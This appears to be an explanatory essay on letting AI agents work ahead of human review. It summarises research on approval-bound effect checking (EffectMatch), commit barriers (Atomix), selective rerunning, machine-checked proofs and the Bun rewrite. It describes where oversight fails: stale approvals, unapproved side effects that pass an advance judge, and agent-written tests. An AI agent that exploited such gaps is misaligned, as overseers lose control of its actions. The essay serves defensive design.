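Approval of a later change can become outdated when an earlier change it builds on is revised, even if nobody rejects the later change. Suppose a reviewer approves the clinic's interface while a colleague is still reading the table. The agent then adds time zones to the table and rebases the interface. The interface's diff looks the same, but nobody has approved it on top of the new table.

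A strict team would cancel the approval of every change that builds on a revised one. If 45% of changes need a revision and colleagues have already approved the later ones, this rule could require about 20 repeat reviews in the ten-change chain. A more lenient team would keep an approval as long as the change still does what the reviewer approved, but someone or something would have to check that.

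Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built such a check for agents that work with business databases. Their system, EffectMatch, compares what an action actually changed with what someone approved. In their main example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Three things can go wrong after that:

- The company may block the vendor before the agent acts, so the approval no longer fits the situation.
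- The database may have an automatic rule that also adds a notification, so the command succeeds but leaves behind something that nobody approved.
- The agent may send a payment request and never receive the reply, so trying again could pay the vendor twice.

EffectMatch requires a list of permitted changes before the agent acts. It ties the list to the current state of the data and to a single execution, so an old approval can't authorise a new action. It then runs the command in an open transaction, records every write, including those made by automatic rules, and compares the writes with the list. If they match, it commits. If a write is extra, missing or different, it rolls everything back and saves a record that blocks dependent tasks, even after a restart. It also blocks them when it can't determine everything the action changed.

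Zhang and colleagues wrote down the correct outcomes for 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks in advance, then introduced faults, such as a skipped or altered write. EffectMatch rejected all 117 faulty results and accepted all 36 results from fault-free runs. A simpler safeguard, which cancelled the work only when a tool reported an error, let all 117 faulty results through. When the researchers removed the link between an approval and a particular execution, the system accepted 45 results based on approvals meant for other executions.

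Another test shows why approving an action in advance isn't enough. It used 38 pairs of actions that looked identical beforehand, but one action in each pair had a hidden side effect. A model judging them in advance allowed both actions in eight pairs and blocked both in the other 30, so it let through eight hidden side effects and stopped 30 harmless actions. A better judge would have faced the same trade-off, because nothing set the two actions apart until they ran. Checking the results afterwards distinguished the two actions in every pair.

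The check added about one millisecond to a typical task, and a stricter version for one kind of database added another 15. Specifying each permitted outcome is probably the greater burden. For a larger test with 206 tasks, the researchers used results saved from earlier fault-free runs instead of specifying outcomes. The experiments also provide little evidence of how often agents cause such faults. In 108 runs with live agents, every agent produced the right result, so there were no faults for EffectMatch to detect.

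Software teams could easily copy the idea of tying an approval to an exact version of the work beneath it, since Git records that version. Comparing outcomes would be harder, because a reviewer can list everything that should happen when a company pays one invoice, but not everything a booking page will ever do.

### Actions that nobody can take back

EffectMatch can undo a database write but not a payment that another company's server has already accepted. Fareed therefore lets an agent start a step early only if the step meets at least one of three conditions:

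- **It has no side effects.** The agent only reads data or drafts text, so a wrong start wastes nothing but computing.
- **It is safe to repeat.** Running the step again with the right input overwrites the wrong result. Setting the time of appointment 12 twice, for example, still leaves one appointment.
- **It stays behind a commit barrier.** The agent prepares an email or a database entry, but the system releases it only after the check has passed.

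A step that meets none of these conditions must wait, however likely it is to succeed, because the expected-value formula covers only wasted computing.

Requiring steps to be repeatable protects less under human review than in Fareed's setting, where the system always runs a failed step again with the correct input. If a reviewer rejects the clinic's table outright, the step is not run again and the wrong appointment stays in place. A team that lets an agent work ahead of human review would have to delete such entries or keep them behind a barrier as well.

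*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides when the effects of an agent's actions become permanent. The system numbers the actions in order and keeps a marker for each resource, such as a file or a customer account, to show how much of the earlier work on it has finished. An action's effects become permanent only when the markers show that all earlier work has finished on every resource the action touched.

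Until then, Atomix handles each action according to whether it can be hidden or undone. It keeps a file edit hidden, so no other transaction can build on it and an abort can't cascade. A hotel has to know about a reservation, so Atomix lets the reservation go ahead and records a compensating action that would cancel it. If the agent drops the plan, Atomix runs the compensating actions in reverse order. These may fail or leave a cancellation fee. Atomix makes up to three more attempts, then logs any remaining problem for a person. An email or a bank transfer has no compensating action, so Atomix holds it until it is safe to send, which may require a person's approval.

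Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix's barrier in 600 runs, some with deliberate faults, that each involved two emails. No email was sent early with the barrier, while all 1,200 were without it. A system that restored an earlier snapshot after each fault and tried again sent 1,351 emails early, because restoring the snapshot couldn't recall the ones already sent and the retries sent some of them twice. In another test, agents tried three approaches in parallel and kept one. Over 20 tasks, the abandoned approaches left 40 files behind in the systems without the barrier and none with it.

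Atomix adds less than a hundredth of a millisecond per step, so the significant delays come from waiting. If an agent hangs, later work on the same resource is stuck until someone intervenes. A slow reviewer would have the same effect if a team made Atomix wait for human approval, though the experiments didn't test this. Some messages also lose their value while they wait, such as a reminder for a nine o'clock appointment that the reviewer approves at ten. The prototype is also limited to a single process and may repeat actions after a crash.

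Holding back a system's outputs doesn't have to slow the work inside it. In *Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (2026), Li, Chandramouli and colleagues let the parts of an online service exchange results before saving them to disk, but hold back anything meant for users until the data it depends on has been saved. This cut response times by up to a factor of ten. The researchers expect little benefit for agents, because an agent's computing takes far longer than saving a file. That reasoning doesn't apply to human review, which often takes longer than the work being reviewed.

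### Redoing only what a correction affects

When a correction arrives, a team can avoid redoing everything. In *RepoMAS*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a group of agents that keeps a map of its task. The map records which subtasks use which results and which requirements each subtask has to meet. If an agent discovers a missing requirement, it files an issue, as a programmer would on GitHub. The system drafts a revised plan, which a validator checks before the system adopts it. RepoMAS then reruns the subtasks that the revision affects directly and everything downstream of them. It keeps the other results as long as their inputs, requirements and assigned agents haven't changed.

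If the clinic's missing requirement is time zones, RepoMAS would redo the table, the interface and the page, but not an unrelated list of doctors' qualifications. If the missing requirement is larger text, RepoMAS would redo only the page.

Switching off this selective rerunning made the results worse. On tasks with incomplete instructions, the score for meeting the requirements fell from 44.7 to 32.4 out of 100. On a standard programming test, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 84.7%. These drops are surprising, because a full rerun should take longer but not produce worse answers. Perhaps the agents sometimes replaced a good result with a bad one. The altered system may also have had some other problem, since the same model working alone solved 87.0% of the programming tasks. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than today's agents, and these scores don't show how much work selective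 rerunning saved.

RepoMAS reruns everything downstream of a correction, although Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the dependent conclusions in their test needed repair. CoAgent's agents redo less work, but they have to identify correctly what a correction affects. Selective rerunning would also limit how much code people have to reread when changes are under review.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

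A fast and reliable verifier removes most of the reason for working ahead, and proof checkers come closest to being one. If verdicts in the ten-change example took six minutes instead of eight hours, an agent that waited for each one would finish in about 12 hours at a 90% approval rate and lose no work built on a rejected change.

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far agents can build on steps that a machine has checked. According to Anthropic, the agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, leaving less than 3% unused. This doesn't count attempts that never passed the checker. The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform on which any agent could split a statement into smaller ones. A shared graph showed which pieces still lacked a proof. Because the platform stored statements and proofs in separate files, an agent could work from a statement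 that another agent was still trying to prove, with a clear record of what each result depended on.

In November, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The agents received 60 statements to prove: the theorem itself and 59 milestones (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Each agent wrote proofs on its own branch and asked to merge them into the main branch, where an automatic grader checked them. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. It also had a better start, because the researchers supplied the milestones, the definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof.

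This kind of checking leaves people with much less to review. Nobody has to read the first proof's 13 million lines to trust its logic. People do need to know that its final statement is Fermat's theorem, and a program confirmed that the statement matches the version in Lean's standard library of mathematics. Definitions that an agent writes for a new project have no such reference version, so a person still has to read them, as the double-rounding case showed.

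Machine checking can also find faults that human review has missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, many of which rely on earlier ones. The agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom called 34 of them noteworthy.

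The most substantial problem was with the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook calls a key theorem in the classification (*The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). Its published proof was wrong, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, so the results that depended on it still hold. If the theorem had been false, mathematicians would have had to check everything built on it.

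The certainty of a machine-checked proof takes a lot of work. Axiom's proof has 43.1 million lines, almost 2,900 for every page of the original, and the first Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens. Most work outside mathematics also has no exact statement for a machine to check.

### The Bun rewrite

Software teams usually have to rely on tests. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The agents had plenty of automatic checks. According to kiriz's *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, they first had to get each of the program's 96 parts to compile. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that the translation soon passed 99.8% of Bun's existing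 tests. Sumner still thought at that point that he would probably throw it away, but he merged it after 11 days of work and $165,000 in model fees.

The evidence on how well this went is mixed. Anthropic's coding agent has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of the agent and found signs that it contained the new version. But the public release was delayed. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of announced dates, starting with July 7, and the release still hadn't appeared by August 17.

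Meanwhile, the backlog of proposed changes to the new code grew. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot account on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. Lockwood and Piirainen are critics of the rewrite, and these numbers don't measure how many faults the tests missed. Many of the pull requests may repair old problems, since Bun's developers said in July that the next version would fix more than 3,000 issues. Still, passing the tests didn't show whether the program was ready for release.

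A theorem that Lean accepts follows from its definitions in every case, whereas a program that passes a test is only shown to work for the inputs in that test. Tests can therefore stop an agent from building on obviously broken code, but they don't show that the code is right, particularly if the agent wrote them itself.

### Less pressure on the reviewer

The remaining arrangements are meant to keep finished downstream work from influencing the verdict. As far as published research shows, nobody has tested them on code review.

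One option is to charge discarded work to whoever chose to continue before review. If a developer lets an agent build on an unapproved table and the reviewer rejects the table, the wasted hours and fees come out of that developer's budget. This gives the developer a reason to consider beforehand whether the time saved is worth the risk.

The charge doesn't cover losses from faults the reviewer misses, though. In the earlier example of 100 doubtful changes, the team lost an extra 300 hours by working ahead, but the developer would have been charged nothing because the reviewer approved every change. To cover that loss, the team would have to charge the developer about three hours per change for the faults that get through, and it would need to know the fault rate to set that amount.

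A charge could also backfire. The reviewer might ignore the rework because someone else is charged for it. Rejecting all 100 changes would then lose the team 900 hours instead of 400. And a developer who faces a large charge has a new reason to press for approval.

Another option is to have a second reviewer estimate the chance of a fault from the base change alone, without knowing what depends on it. A colleague who knows how much rework a rejection would cause then decides whether to accept the change. That way, the amount of finished work can affect how much risk the team accepts, but not the estimate of that risk. This guards against the kind of optimism that Arkes and Blumer found in people with a nearly finished plane.

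The second reading takes up scarce review time, so it makes sense mainly for changes that support a lot of other work. If a rejection would lose the team nine hours and the first reviewer sees a 10% chance of a fault, an extra hour of reading is worthwhile if it settles the doubt. However, the second reviewer can't use any evidence the finished work provides. Keeping the reviewer uninformed may also be difficult in a small team where everyone has already seen the booking page.

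A simpler version needs only one reviewer, who reads the base change, estimates the chance of a fault in writing, and only then looks at what the agent has built on it. The reviewer may still revise the estimate afterwards, but the team can see the revision and ask why.
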